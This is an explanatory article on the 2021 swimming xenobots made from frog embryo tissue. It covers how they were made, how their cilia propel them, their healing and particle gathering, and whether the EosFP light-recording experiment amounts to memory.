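# The 2021 xenobots, their swimming by cilia and their molecular record of light

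## What are xenobots, and how were those of 2021 made?

Xenobots are small self-moving constructs made of living cells or tissue from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. They measure less than a millimetre across and contain no metal, plastic or electronics. Biologists at Tufts University and computer scientists at the University of Vermont built the first ones, which Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues described in January 2020 in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*. Those xenobots crawled using heart muscle, and a computer search produced their shapes. On 31 March 2021, Douglas Blackiston, Emma Lederer, Sam Kriegman, Simon Garnier, Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin described a second kind in *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, published in the journal *Science Robotics*.

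The 2021 paper reported that a piece of tissue cut from a very young frog embryo and left in a dish closes into a ball, grows a coat of cilia (microscopic hairs that beat and push fluid along) and swims. These balls, the xenobots, healed after injury, and groups of them swept loose particles into piles, which the researchers also studied in simulation. Some xenobots carried a fluorescent protein that turns permanently from green to red under violet light, so an observer could tell afterwards which ones the light had reached. The researchers called this record a molecular memory.

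Four of the six authors had made the 2020 designs together: Levin and Blackiston at Tufts, and Bongard and Kriegman at Vermont. Garnier and Lederer, a member of Levin's laboratory, joined them for the second paper. The money came from the Lifelong Learning Machines program of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and from the Allen Discovery Program, a philanthropic fund. Kriegman and colleagues acknowledged support from both programs, and from the National Science Foundation, for the 2020 designs.

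### The 2020 designs

The 2020 designs were built from simulated cubes, some passive to represent skin and others contracting to represent heart muscle. Kriegman and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for arrangements of these cubes that met a goal, such as travelling as far as possible in ten seconds. The algorithm started with random bodies, then repeatedly simulated how each one moved, deleted the poor movers and replaced them with altered copies of the good ones. They ran it 100 times from different random starts, which took months on a supercomputer, according to the University of Vermont's *Team Builds First Living Robots*.

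The first round produced designs that moved well in simulation but could not work in a dish. The team had simulated them on dry land with finely timed contractions, and the best designs bounded, spending an average of 47 per cent of each stride off the ground. Living tissue is denser than water and drags its underside along the bottom. For the second round, the programmers simulated the bodies under water and gave every muscle cube a random timing, since they could not specify when heart cells in an unfamiliar arrangement would contract. The new designs touched the ground 93.3 per cent of the time. Kriegman and colleagues kept those that still moved when the timing changed again. They rejected any that were more than half muscle, and any with notches too narrow to last, because living tissue closed gaps smaller than about 0.1 millimetres.

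Blackiston, the group's microsurgeon, then built the chosen shape by hand. For the constructs that moved, the team laid future heart tissue from one set of embryos between two pieces of future skin from another set. The three layers healed together in an hour. The team carved with forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick. For shapes without muscle, they separated the tissue of five embryos into single cells, let the cells clump together again, and carved the clump over about three hours.

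Frog embryo skin naturally grows cilia, which would have moved the constructs in a way that the simulation left out. So the team injected the embryos at the four-cell stage with messenger RNA for part of a protein called Notch, which stops multiciliated cells (skin cells with a hundred or more cilia each) from forming. Any remaining movement had to come from muscle pushing against the dish.

In his doctoral thesis, *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine* (2020), Kriegman recorded that the finished constructs were 650 to 750 micrometres across and contained about 5,000 cells. The simulated body had to fit within 448 cubes, so each cube stood for many cells. A patent application on the same work, *Engineered Multicellular Organisms* (2023), adds that the carving started from a sphere of 10,000 cells, so about half the material was wasted. The constructs only roughly matched the computer's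 design. When Kriegman compared photographs with the design, the largest mismatch in the position of either tissue averaged 323 micrometres, or 38 per cent of the construct's greatest diameter.

Even so, the design behaved partly as the simulation predicted. The team built six copies of it and filmed each for ten minutes at a time. All six moved in the predicted direction, but one hardly moved at all, and Kriegman conservatively counted five successes. If each had moved in one of four directions at random, five or more successes out of six would occur about once in 200 experiments. When the team turned them on their backs, only one of the six made appreciable headway. These results are decent evidence that the arrangement of tissue mattered, though they come from only six individuals of a single design.

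Their speed is harder to establish. Kriegman and colleagues reported direction and net displacement in body lengths, but their main text gives no measured speed. *Engineered Multicellular Organisms* claims constructs that move at "at least about 1 mm/minute", but a patent claim defines what the applicants want to own and should not be treated as a measurement. The sources differ a little on life span. The paper says the constructs explored their dish for "days or weeks" without added nutrients, while Bongard told the University of Vermont that they were finished after seven days.

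### The animal cap

The 2021 xenobots start from a single tissue, the animal cap. A frog's egg has a dark upper half, called the animal half, and a pale lower half heavy with yolk. Within hours of fertilisation, repeated division turns the egg into a hollow ball of cells, the blastula. The animal cap is the roof over the hollow, a sheet a few cells thick. In an intact embryo, its cells go on to form the skin and the nervous system.

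Embryologists have used the cap for decades as an explant, a piece of tissue kept alive in a dish. It is easy to cut out, and signalling molecules added to the dish can turn it into muscle, nerve or other tissues, so it is convenient for testing what such molecules do. With no added signal, it becomes skin. Kriegman and colleagues relied on this default in 2020, noting that cap cells at this stage are largely pluripotent (able to become many kinds of tissue) but turn into the embryo's outer layer without further intervention.

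The starting cells had not yet specialised when they were cut out. They specialise afterwards, in the dish, and the swimming body is the product of that development. Quanta Magazine's *Cells Form Into ‘Xenobots’ on Their Own* (2021), published the same day as the paper, wrongly described the starting cells as already specialised into skin. Biologists had long known that a lone cap makes skin, so whether the swimming balls deserve a new name became one of the disputes about the paper.

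### From cut tissue to swimming ball

The experimenter lets a fertilised egg develop to stage 9 of *Xenopus* development, a late blastula, then cuts off the animal cap with fine forceps and puts it in a dish of mild salt solution. The cut edges draw together, and within about an hour the sheet has healed into a ball. Skin cells tend to shrink their exposed surface after damage, which helps an animal close its wounds. In a free piece of tissue with a raw edge all the way round, this shrinking produces a sphere.

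The ball then stays at 14°C, which is cool for a frog embryo and slows its development. Over the next four days, its cells turn into the usual cell types of embryonic frog skin, including cells that secrete mucus, cells that regulate salts, and multiciliated cells. The cilia keep mucus and water moving over a tadpole's body, which is much too large for them to propel quickly, but the same beating moves a ball half a millimetre wide.

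Blackiston and colleagues used whole pieces of tissue throughout. They did not separate the cap into single cells, add heart muscle, or use a scaffold or mould to hold the tissue in shape. No computer designed the living 2021 xenobots, unlike those of 2020, whose designs came from an evolutionary algorithm. The simulations in the 2021 paper dealt with how groups of swimmers gather particles. This difference is easy to miss because the two papers share most of their authors and a name for their constructs, and because the computer search was the most striking part of the first paper.

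The new method took much less labour. A moving construct of 2020 needed injected embryos, heart tissue from a second, older set of donors, an hour of healing in layers and then microsurgery under a microscope. A swimming xenobot needs one cut and four days of waiting, so one person can prepare many at a time. The cilia, which the team had previously suppressed, now provided the movement, and the tissue's tendency to close gaps, which had limited what Blackiston could carve, now produced the shape. In exchange, the experimenter gave up control over that shape, because a cap left alone becomes a ball.

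To make the 2021 xenobots, a person chose the tissue and the embryonic stage, cut out a piece, and kept it away from the rest of the embryo, whose signals would otherwise have directed part of it towards becoming brain. The piece then rounded up and grew cilia without help. Quanta Magazine wrote that the new xenobots took shape "entirely without human guidance or assistance", which is true only of those last two steps.

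### Size, cells and life span

A finished 2021 xenobot contained 3,026 ± 180 cells, roughly three-fifths as many as the 2020 designs, and was somewhat smaller. Quanta Magazine gave the number of cells as "dozens" or "a few hundred", which is too low by a factor of ten or more. Average diameters ran from 487 to 602 micrometres, about half the width of the egg that the tissue came from. Because volume grows with the cube of the diameter, a ball 602 micrometres wide holds nearly twice as much tissue as one 487 micrometres wide.

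The animal cap can form nervous tissue, but the researchers examined 24 xenobots and found no neurons. A sample that small is statistically compatible with neurons in up to about one xenobot in eight, but the result agrees with what embryologists expect of an untreated cap. It means that the xenobots' swimming has to be explained without a nervous system.

In plain salt solution the xenobots lived for 9 to 10 days. They have no mouth or gut, but they can live that long without eating because a frog's egg contains all the food the embryo will use before it can feed. The egg divides without growing, so every cell receives a share of the yolk, which it stores as small grains and digests. Cells in a cut-out cap keep their share. The 2020 designs lived on the same yolk supply, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Assemble Frog Stem Cells Into First ‘Living Machines’* (2020) reported that they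 died after about a week, when the yolk was gone. The 2021 xenobots may have lived longer partly because they had no heart muscle. Kriegman and colleagues had capped the share of muscle in the 2020 designs partly because contracting tissue uses so much more energy. But beating cilia use energy too, and the 2020 life spans are stated so loosely that the difference of two or three days may not be real.

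When the yolk runs out, the cells die and the ball falls apart in the water. Bongard described the remains of the 2020 designs as "just dead skin cells". The swimmers also leave only dead skin cells, because they are made entirely of skin.

Xenobots live longer when fed. Blackiston and colleagues kept some alive for more than 90 days in a nutrient culture medium. Quanta Magazine called such cases rare, so the figure is better read as what is possible with feeding than as a normal life span. The long-lived xenobots began to change form, but they never resembled any stage between a frog's embryo and its tadpole.

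## How do they swim, heal and gather particles?

### Swimming with cilia

A cilium moves water because its outward and return strokes differ. In the power stroke, it stands up from the skin and sweeps through the water. In the recovery stroke, it folds down and returns close to the skin, where it drags less water along. A stiff hair waving back and forth would push the water one way and then pull it all back, because at this scale water's viscosity affects motion far more than its inertia does. For the same reason, a xenobot would drift only a few micrometres further if its cilia stopped.

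Boselli, Jullien and colleagues (2021), in *Fluid Mechanics of Mosaic Ciliated Tissues*, filmed these strokes from the side on the skin of whole frog embryos. The cilia were about 15 micrometres long and beat 20 to 30 times a second, with tips reaching roughly 1 millimetre a second. Each multiciliated cell carried about 100 cilia, which beat out of step. Some were returning while others pushed, so the whole bundle delivered the force of only 50 to 60 cilia.

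These bundles cover about 7.5 per cent of an embryo's skin and sit 40 to 80 micrometres apart. The current from one bundle fades quickly with distance, but the currents of many bundles pushing the same way add up. They merge less than a tenth of a millimetre above the skin into a single stream running from head to tail.

A xenobot has no head or tail, and its bundles of cilia don't have to all push the same way. The 2021 team found that the cilia within a cell lined up with one another, and that the flow around the whole xenobot matched its movement. Water streamed along both sides of xenobots that travelled straight, ran in a circle around spinning ones, and was disorganised around idle ones.

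Xenobots have more than twice as many multiciliated cells per unit of surface as embryos of the same age, according to Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells freed*. At twice the embryo's density, a ball 550 micrometres wide would carry about 500 of these cells and 50,000 cilia. The extra cells probably add less thrust than their number suggests, because each bundle works in water that its neighbours have already set moving. Boselli and colleagues put the force of one bundle at

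F = F₀ / (1 + 3λ(ℓ/d)³),

where F₀ is the force of a bundle on its own, ℓ the length of the cilia, d the spacing between bundles, and λ a measure of how strongly the bundle responds to surrounding flow, about 8.6 in the frog. With their figures, doubling the number of bundles raises the total force by only about a third. The formula assumes flat skin with every bundle pushing in the same direction, so for a xenobot it is a rough guide.

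To test whether the cilia cause the movement, the 2021 team treated xenobots with NotchICD, the part of the Notch protein that had kept cilia off the 2020 designs. The treated xenobots did not move. Notch also affects how other cells develop, however, so they may have lacked more than cilia. Bhattaram, Golestan and colleagues avoided this problem in *AggreBots* (2025) by growing similar swimming balls from human airway cells, some of them with mutations in the gene *CCDC39* that leave the cilia in place but unable to beat. The mutant balls developed normally but hardly moved.

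The fastest xenobots swam at more than 100 micrometres a second, or one body length every five or six seconds. Water flows over an embryo's skin at about 0.6 millimetres a second. In theory, a sphere that drove water backwards at that speed around its middle would swim at two thirds of it, about 0.4 millimetres a second. The xenobots' top speed is therefore roughly a quarter of what well-aligned cilia might achieve. The shortfall probably comes partly from bundles of cilia pushing against one another and partly from drag near the floor of the dish.

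### Paths, mazes and a narrow tube

The team tracked eight xenobots for 12 hours and sorted their movement into four states, including idling and circling. A xenobot that was idling or circling had less than a 5 per cent chance of leaving that state at each step of the analysis. One would expect this of a body whose cilia point in fixed directions, since the same push produces the same path until something disturbs it. Twelve hours is long enough to describe each xenobot's movement well, but eight xenobots are too few to estimate reliably how common each kind of path is.

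Xenobots also swam through mazes and through a glass capillary 580 micrometres wide. A xenobot 500 micrometres across would have only 40 micrometres to spare on each side, and the largest xenobots were wider than the tube. Five of the 12 tested, or 42 per cent, reached the other end. With so few trials, the true success rate could lie anywhere between about 15 and 72 per cent. The results show that cilia can drive a xenobot through a confined space, but they are not evidence that it navigates, because a body that keeps moving and slides along walls will sometimes come out at the far end.

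The 2021 paper calls predicting the behaviour of a single swimmer an open problem. Its first author, Blackiston, later put more stress on regularity. In *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023), which presents the coauthors' separate views of the work, he says the cilia and muscle behave "like windup toys in a predictable and stereotyped manner". Both statements can be true, because a xenobot that is already circling will probably go on circling, but the experimenter who cuts the tissue cannot yet tell whether it will circle.

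### Healing a cut

To test healing, the team cut 15 xenobots halfway across. Most of the closure happened within five minutes, and all 15 survived. The speed is less surprising because the original scrap of tissue closes into a ball in the same way.

Closing a cut is simpler than regeneration, in which an animal regrows a missing part. The xenobots had lost no part, and a ball of skin has no limb or organ to rebuild. Kriegman argued in Blackiston and colleagues' essay that models of sticky particles clinging together can account for the healing. On that view, the wound closes through the local behaviour of its cells, and the xenobot needs no representation of its earlier shape.

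### Piles of particles

When the team left groups of xenobots among loose particles for 12 hours, the particles ended up in piles. This could happen without any plan. A swimming xenobot pushes along whatever is in its way and leaves it behind when it turns. A heap is harder to move than a single particle, so particles would tend to collect where others already lie.

The researchers used a simulation to test whether such a simple process was enough. They put five bodies among 1,225 small blocks of debris. The bodies had no sensors, so they could not detect the debris or each other, but they could collide with both. The researchers scored each trial by the number of pairs of blocks that lay close together.

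The team then searched for better gatherers with an evolutionary algorithm, the same kind of search used for the 2020 designs. Each run tested 40 candidate designs at a time over 500 generations, for up to 20,000 trials, and the team simulated hundreds of thousands of swarms in all. In some runs the body's shape was fixed and only its propulsion could evolve, while in others the shape could evolve too.

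| What the search could change | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Propulsion, with a fixed shape | about 1,099 | 4,278 |
| Shape as well | 688 | 12,672 |

Evolving the shape made the final score about three times higher, but the piles need not have been three times larger, because the score counts pairs of blocks that are close together. A tight heap of n blocks contains n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so a heap of 93 blocks would score 4,278 and a heap of 160 would score about 12,700. Shape still clearly mattered in the simulation, and the best designs were not balls.

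The paper did not test these evolved shapes as living swarms. The closest test came in November 2021, when the same laboratories published a search for shapes that gather loose frog cells. Brown's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* describes living C-shaped xenobots from that project pushing stem cells into piles. The piled cells could grow into new swimmers, though Blackiston called the process fragile because the experimenter has to balance several conditions. The C-shaped xenobots are evidence that a computer-designed gatherer can work in living tissue, but they came from a different search with a different goal, so they don't confirm the gain predicted for the debris swarms.

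### Do they sense anything?

The simulation showed that piles can form without sensing, but it does not rule out sensing in living xenobots, because a swarm that sensed particles might leave the same piles. The simpler explanation, that xenobots do not sense the particles, is the better starting point, but it needs evidence from the xenobots themselves.

Engineers use the term open-loop control for movement that uses no information from sensing, such as a wind-up car driving into a wall. Kriegman wrote in 2023 that the xenobots reported up to then had "no known mechanism of sensor–motor coordination". He accepted that individual cells sense and signal to their neighbours, but his claim was about the whole body. A xenobot sometimes turns round suddenly or returns to an object as if examining it. He argued that a bundle of motors with no sensors does the same when something tips it into a new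 orientation, so this behaviour alone cannot show whether sensing guides a xenobot's movement.

Cilia also react to moving water in a purely mechanical way. When Boselli and colleagues pumped water along an embryo's skin in the direction of the power stroke, the bundles of cilia pushed less hard, and their tips sped up by only about a quarter of the added flow. A xenobot swimming past a wall or another xenobot meets altered currents, which could change its thrust. If this made it turn, an observer might mistake the turn for a response to something it had sensed.

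The best evidence that xenobots respond to stimuli comes from Pai and colleagues. They found that several genes associated with hearing and touch were more active in xenobots than in embryos of the same age, so they tried vibration. They filmed seven xenobots for ten minutes before, during and after a 300-hertz vibration too gentle to move the liquid visibly. During the vibration, the xenobots changed from rotating to travelling in straighter lines or arcs, and their peak speed rose. Afterwards they went back to rotating.

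Nine one-day-old xenobots, which had not yet grown cilia, stayed still when vibrated, so the vibration was not simply shaking the xenobots along. Five embryos gliding on their cilia carried on as before, which suggests that vibration does not directly alter how cilia beat. But Pai and colleagues had given the embryos tricaine to stop their muscles twitching, and this anaesthetic also blocks sensory responses, so the drug may be why the embryos did not respond. Neither result rules out the possibility that vibration tips a swimming xenobot into a new position, the effect Kriegman had warned about.

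In a sample of seven, xenobots changed their movement when the dish vibrated, but nobody has traced the steps from vibration to cilia. One possible route, which needs no neurons, is through small cells that release serotonin, a signalling chemical that makes cilia beat faster. Frog skin contains these cells, and so do xenobots.

### Rearranging the cilia

If the arrangement of cilia determines the path, an experimenter should be able to choose a path by arranging the cilia. Bhattaram and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, tried this with their human airway tissue. They started with balls of 500 stem cells each. Fully grown balls would not fuse because their beating cilia pushed them apart, so the team joined day-old balls, which had no working cilia. Two balls made a rod, three a triangle and four a diamond. The team called these structures AggreBots.

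Triangular and diamond-shaped AggreBots travelled faster than single spheres made from the same number of cells. This fits the idea that a less compact body has more surface, and so more cilia, for its volume. Rods were not significantly faster. Shape alone had little effect on the path, and most AggreBots moved in loops.

The team had more success when they included inactive modules, whose cilia do not beat because of a *CCDC39* mutation. Cells from neighbouring modules did not mix, so each AggreBot kept distinct active and inactive regions. Replacing active modules with inactive ones generally made rod-shaped and triangular AggreBots move more slowly and turn more tightly.

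The clearest result came from diamonds with two active and two inactive modules, which the team built in a symmetrical and a lopsided arrangement. The two versions differed only in where the working cilia sat. The lopsided diamonds were more likely to travel in loops, while the symmetrical ones mostly turned on the spot. A computer sorted 323 filmed AggreBots into three groups by speed, straightness and body proportions. The group with the tightest turns included 97 per cent of the symmetrical diamonds and 39 per cent of the lopsided ones.

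This is stronger evidence for the role of arrangement than the flow patterns around xenobots, because the experimenters set the arrangement in advance. Their control was still incomplete. Bhattaram and colleagues acknowledge that a single design can move in several ways, and the symmetrical diamonds were an exception because they behaved nearly uniformly. Everything the builder controls is also fixed at assembly. An AggreBot cannot change course in response to what it meets, so it too runs open-loop.

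### Adding neurons

*Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* (Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes frog constructs with added nerve cells, which the team called neurobots. Animal cap cells become neural if they are kept apart for three hours. The team treated cells from about 50 embryos this way, let them clump together, and placed a clump inside a fresh animal cap during the half hour before it closed. The cap grew its usual ciliated skin, and the implanted cells became neurons, with fibres that reached towards the surface and proteins typical of the junctions between nerve cells.

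The team filmed nearly 50 neurobots and 48 constructs without neurons for half an hour each. The two groups did not differ significantly in average speed, distance travelled or the share of the dish they covered. Neurobots were idle less often and followed more complex paths. The team measured complexity by counting the repeating rhythms in each path, so a steady circle scored one and a path of loops within loops scored more. Both differences only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.037 and p = 0.039). Since the team compared at least six measures of movement, one or two such results could easily be due to chance.

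To check whether the neurons were responsible, Fotowat and colleagues implanted cells that they had not kept apart long enough to become neural. These sham neurobots also swam somewhat more complex paths than ordinary constructs, though not significantly so, and the team concluded that something other than nerve signals accounted for at least part of the effect. Neurobots with more nerve fibres did not have reliably more complex paths. Neurobots were also larger and had fewer multiciliated cells for their surface area, either of which could affect how they swam.

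A drug test gave more evidence that the neurons affect how neurobots move. Pentylenetetrazole causes seizures in animals by blocking receptors for GABA, a chemical that quietens neurons. In the drug, the paths of 14 of 16 ordinary constructs became simpler, while the neurobots showed no consistent change. The difference between the groups was significant, and it did not appear when the team moved other constructs into plain medium. But mucus-secreting skin cells also have GABA receptors, which may be why the drug affected constructs without neurons. The neurobots' altered skin could therefore have changed the drug's effect on them.

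To see whether the neurons were working, the team made some neurobots with a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell, which happens when a neuron fires. The implanted cells were active in every neurobot the team recorded. But the team could not test whether a particular burst of activity came before a particular turn, because the neurobots rolled out of focus, flattened ones tended to swim less, and no two had the same wiring.

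## What did the light experiment show, and is it memory?

Some of the 2021 xenobots recorded light with a fluorescent protein called EosFP. Biologists call its change from green to red photoconversion, and they normally use it to mark a few cells in living tissue and follow where those cells go.

### How EosFP changes colour

EosFP comes from a stony coral, *Lobophyllia hemprichii*. Like other fluorescent proteins, it absorbs light and gives off light of a longer wavelength. The part that glows, the chromophore, forms inside the folded protein from three neighbouring amino acids: histidine, tyrosine and glycine. Electrons spread out along a run of alternating single and double bonds in the chromophore, and the length of that run largely determines the colour. Freshly made EosFP glows green.

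Violet light of about 390 nanometres breaks the protein's backbone beside the histidine. The run of alternating bonds can then extend into the histidine's ring, and a longer run gives off light of lower energy. The peak of the glow moves from 516 nanometres (green) to 581 (orange-red), according to *Visualizing the actin cytoskeleton in living plant cells*, a study that used the same protein. The cell cannot rejoin the broken backbone, so the change is irreversible. The blue light that makes the green form glow hardly converts it, so an observer can check the colour without erasing the difference between exposed and unexposed xenobots.

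### Making xenobots that record light

The team injected messenger RNA for EosFP into all four cells of a four-cell embryo. Messenger RNA is a temporary set of instructions for making a protein. Every later cell descends from those four, so the animal cap the team cut out at the blastula stage already carried the instructions. The xenobots glowed green, and violet light turned them fully red within two minutes.

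The red glow lasted, but green gradually reappeared beside it because the cells still held some of the injected RNA and kept making new EosFP, which starts out green. *A Post-Surgical Retinal Progenitor Cell Niche is the Primary Source of Embryonic Eye Regrowth* (2026) tracked the same process in *Xenopus* embryos for five days, after converting EosFP in part of an injured eye, as the eye regrew. Red stayed stronger than green throughout, but the gap had clearly narrowed by the third day, partly because dividing cells diluted the red protein. An observer therefore has to look for red rather than a lack of green, and the record becomes harder to read as it ages.

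The eye researchers also had to allow for EosFP that turned red on its own over time. They measured the red-to-green ratio in the area they had lit, which helped them separate deliberate conversion from this background.

### Ten xenobots and a spot of light

To test the record, the team put 10 xenobots in a dish 5 centimetres wide and shone violet light on a spot 7 millimetres across, 20 millimetres from where the xenobots started. The xenobots swam freely for two hours, according to the main text of the 2021 paper and the University of Vermont's *Scientists Create Next Generation Living Robots*, though the paper's figure legend gives one hour. When the team imaged them two days later, three of the 10 were red.

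The spot covered (7/50)², or about 2 per cent, of the dish. Three xenobots in ten entered it, but this does not suggest that light attracted them, because the protein records whether a xenobot was in the spot at any time, while 2 per cent is the chance of finding it there at any one moment if it could be anywhere in the dish. At the top speed of about 100 micrometres a second, a xenobot could reach the spot in a little over three minutes and cover 72 centimetres in two hours. If each one set off in a straight line in a random direction, about one in 18 would hit the spot on the first pass. Every turn would give a xenobot another chance, though one that circled near the start might never reach the spot.

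With only ten xenobots, the share that would turn red in a larger test is very uncertain (the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent). That uncertainty matters less than it would in a test of navigation, because the team was not trying to show that xenobots find light. The more important question is whether the three red xenobots had entered the spot and the other seven had stayed out.

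To answer that, one would need to film the xenobots swimming and compare each one's track with its colour two days later. With only a count of colours, a xenobot that crossed the spot and stayed green would look the same as one that never reached it. Such misses are plausible because a xenobot swimming at top speed would cross the middle of the spot in 70 seconds, and full conversion took up to two minutes. If the spot was no brighter than the light in the first test, a single quick crossing might have converted only part of the protein, and someone would have had to decide how much red was enough to count the xenobot as red.

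A xenobot could have turned red without entering the lit spot, through stray light, handling or the slow spontaneous conversion seen in the frog eye. A control group in an identical dish with the lamp off would show how often that happens. The seven green xenobots partly serve as a control, since they shared the dish and the two-day wait. They make it unlikely that background conversion affected the whole batch, but it could still have turned one or two xenobots red.

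Even a perfectly accurate record would show only whether the xenobot had met enough violet light, which is one bit of information. It wouldn't show when or where the xenobot met the light, or how many times. The amount of red could in principle indicate the dose, but a long stay in dim light and a short stay in bright light could leave the same colour.

### A record, a changed response and learning

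Lissek (2025), writing about learning and memory in molecular networks, defines memory broadly as a set of processes for encoding, maintaining and retrieving information. In the xenobot, violet light encodes the information by breaking the protein, and the red protein maintains it, but a person with a microscope has to retrieve it. A film badge similarly records a radiation worker's exposure, and a technician later develops it to estimate the dose. Whether the xenobot's record counts as memory under Lissek's definition depends on whether the person and the microscope count as part of the system.

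A stricter definition of memory requires the stored information to affect what the organism does later. Bacteria can meet this standard. Carnegie Mellon University described experiments by Josiah Kratz and collaborators in which the growth of bacteria depended on their past environments as well as their current one, so two cells in identical surroundings could behave differently. In the light experiment, the team added the coral protein EosFP as a label, and nothing in the design links its colour to the cilia. A xenobot that has turned red therefore cannot use this change to avoid the lit spot, return to it or swim differently.

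Learning is a change in behaviour that comes from experience, and biologists have standard tests for it. The simplest form is habituation, which *Habituation as optimal filtering* defines as a reduced response to repeated stimuli. The plant *Mimosa* folds its leaflets when touched but stops after repeated touches. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when tapped and gradually stops contracting if the taps continue. To show that this is habituation, an experimenter must rule out exhaustion, usually by showing that a different or stronger stimulus still produces the response.

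The results in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor* (Rajan, Albright and colleagues, 2026) fit a model in which repeated taps inactivate touch receptors on the cell's surface, so that later taps have less effect. Forgetting appears to require the cell to make new protein. When a habituated *Stentor* divided, its offspring could keep the habituation. In both *Stentor* and the xenobots, experience leaves a lasting chemical change in a protein. The altered protein in *Stentor* is part of the route from the tap to the contraction, so the change affects the next response, whereas the altered protein in the xenobot doesn't affect its behavior, and observers use a microscope to read it.

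Levin knew these distinctions. In the same year as the light experiment, he and Charles Abramson, a psychologist who studies animal learning, published *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, a primer for bioengineers. The light experiment did not test behaviour in that way, and "molecular memory" is a defensible name for it only if the reader knows that the evidence comes from the molecule rather than the swimmer's behaviour.

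### The case for a proof of principle

The 2021 paper reasonably described the light experiment as a proof of principle. The team showed that they could add a recording molecule at the start of development, that the tissue still rounded up, grew cilia and swam, and that the record lasted for two days after the event. Nobody had to steer the xenobots or watch them while they swam. If small biodegradable swimmers are ever to survey places that are hard to observe, they would need all of these features.

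The researchers proposed extending the method to other stimuli. The University of Vermont gave radioactive contamination, chemical pollutants, drugs and signs of disease as examples. The researchers also suggested recording several stimuli in one xenobot, and making xenobots respond to a stimulus, for example by releasing a compound.

Each of these extensions needs parts that the experiment did not include. Violet light acts on EosFP directly, so the protein is both the detector and the record. A pollutant would not change the protein's colour, so the cell would need a receptor for the pollutant and a way for that receptor to leave a lasting mark, such as by switching on a gene for a coloured protein. Biologists have gene switches that respond to certain drugs and metals, but these normally require added DNA. The team injected only messenger RNA, from which cells make protein whether or not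 a stimulus is present.

Recording several stimuli would require a separate mark for each. An observer could distinguish 2ⁿ combinations with *n* independent yes-or-no marks. Two marks, for example, would show whether a xenobot had encountered neither stimulus, either one alone, or both, but not which came first. EosFP would be hard to use outdoors because the violet light in sunlight would convert it wherever the xenobot went.

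A triggered response would matter most for the question of memory, because it would require a link between the stimulus and something the xenobot does. If that link lasted after the stimulus had gone, the xenobot would have a stored state that changed its later behaviour. In the 2023 essay by Blackiston and colleagues, Kriegman wrote that genetic modification might one day give xenobots "sense-guided behavior, action alternatives, memory, learning". He had coauthored a paper reporting a molecular memory two years earlier, so he evidently did not regard the colour change as memory in the behavioural sense. In his own part of the essay, Blackiston also treated designs that sense and respond to their surroundings as a future goal.

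### Later tests of lasting responses

The xenobots that Pai and colleagues vibrated resumed rotating afterwards, so they showed a response but no memory of it. Repeating the vibration many times would test for habituation, in which the response fades.

A March 2026 preprint, *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct*, tested for lasting effects of chemicals rather than light. Cowing (2026) published its abstract on Astrobiology.com. The researchers used spherical xenobots with no added genes or sculpting. They briefly exposed some to an extract of *Xenopus* embryo cells and others to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Damaged cells leak ATP, which neighbouring cells can detect, so both treatments may mimic injury to nearby tissue.

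Both chemicals changed the xenobots' paths. The researchers mapped the water flow around each xenobot using particle image velocimetry, which calculates the flow's speed and direction from how specks move between video frames. The regions of strong and weak thrust shifted after exposure, although the cilia's beating did not change. These observations came from four xenobots exposed to extract and five exposed to ATP. Even if all of them responded, the true response rate could be as low as about 40 per cent for the extract and 48 per cent for ATP.

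The claim of memory rests on effects that remained after exposure. The two chemicals left different long-term changes in gene activity, and exposure also altered the patterns of calcium signals across the xenobots' tissue. This goes further than the light experiment because the xenobots' own cells produced the trace, with no coral protein, and the trace differed according to the stimulus. If exposure had merely stressed the tissue, one might expect both chemicals to leave much the same trace.

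But researchers can detect a lasting change in gene activity without showing that the xenobots use it. Injury, infection and heat can also alter a tissue's gene activity for some time, and biologists do not always call the result a memory. To test whether xenobots use the trace, an experimenter could wait until the swimming of treated xenobots had returned to normal, then expose them and untreated xenobots to the same chemical. If the two groups responded differently, the earlier exposure would have changed the later response. The change in swimming after a brief exposure is promising, but it could also be a slow recovery from the chemical.

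Gene activity also varies widely between individual xenobots, which makes a trace of past exposure harder to detect. Pai and colleagues estimated that 96 per cent of the genes they included varied more in xenobots than in embryos of the same age, and that the variation relative to the mean was on average about twice as large. They had only three pooled samples of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain, but variation on that scale would make it easy to mistake a difference between batches for an effect of past exposure.

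### Levin's argument for memory without a brain

Levin's view of memory is much broader than the light experiment requires. In a 2026 interview, IAI TV's *Michael Levin*, he argued that the molecular machinery behind memory in the brain also exists elsewhere in the body. He called the idea that only brains have memory "just an assumption, not an established scientific fact". He said his group had applied the methods of behavioural science to cells and tissues and found that they could remember and learn.

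Lissek traces the idea to the German researchers Ewald Hering and Valentin Haecker, who suggested in the 19th and early 20th centuries that memory might be a universal property of living matter. *Stentor* and the bacteria support at least a weaker version of the idea, that an organism can store information and act on it without neurons.

Levin's best-known behavioural evidence comes from flatworms, which can regrow a head from a piece of tail. According to Scientific American, worms that had learned to find liver in a rough-floored dish lost their heads and grew new ones. They then went for the food more quickly than regrown worms that had lived in smooth dishes. Something that affected later behaviour had apparently survived the loss of the brain. But the worms had new brains by the time of the test, so the experiment concerns where the information was kept and does not show that a worm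 could use it without a brain.

Much of Levin's case in the interview concerns "pattern memories", his term for stored information about the shape that a group of cells should build. He argues that cells joined in electrical networks hold this information, and that changing it can make animals grow organs in unusual places or can repair birth defects. Xenobots interest him because evolution never selected frog cells for making them, which raises the question of where the pattern comes from. His argument is about how bodies form, so a xenobot could have a pattern memory in his sense and still retain nothing from its two hours in a dish.

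His examples therefore do not settle whether an individual xenobot remembers events. For xenobots themselves, he cited their reaction to sound, which is evidence that they respond to present conditions. This reaction somewhat weakens Kriegman's 2023 statement that no xenobot had a known mechanism linking sensing to movement, but it does not identify such a mechanism.

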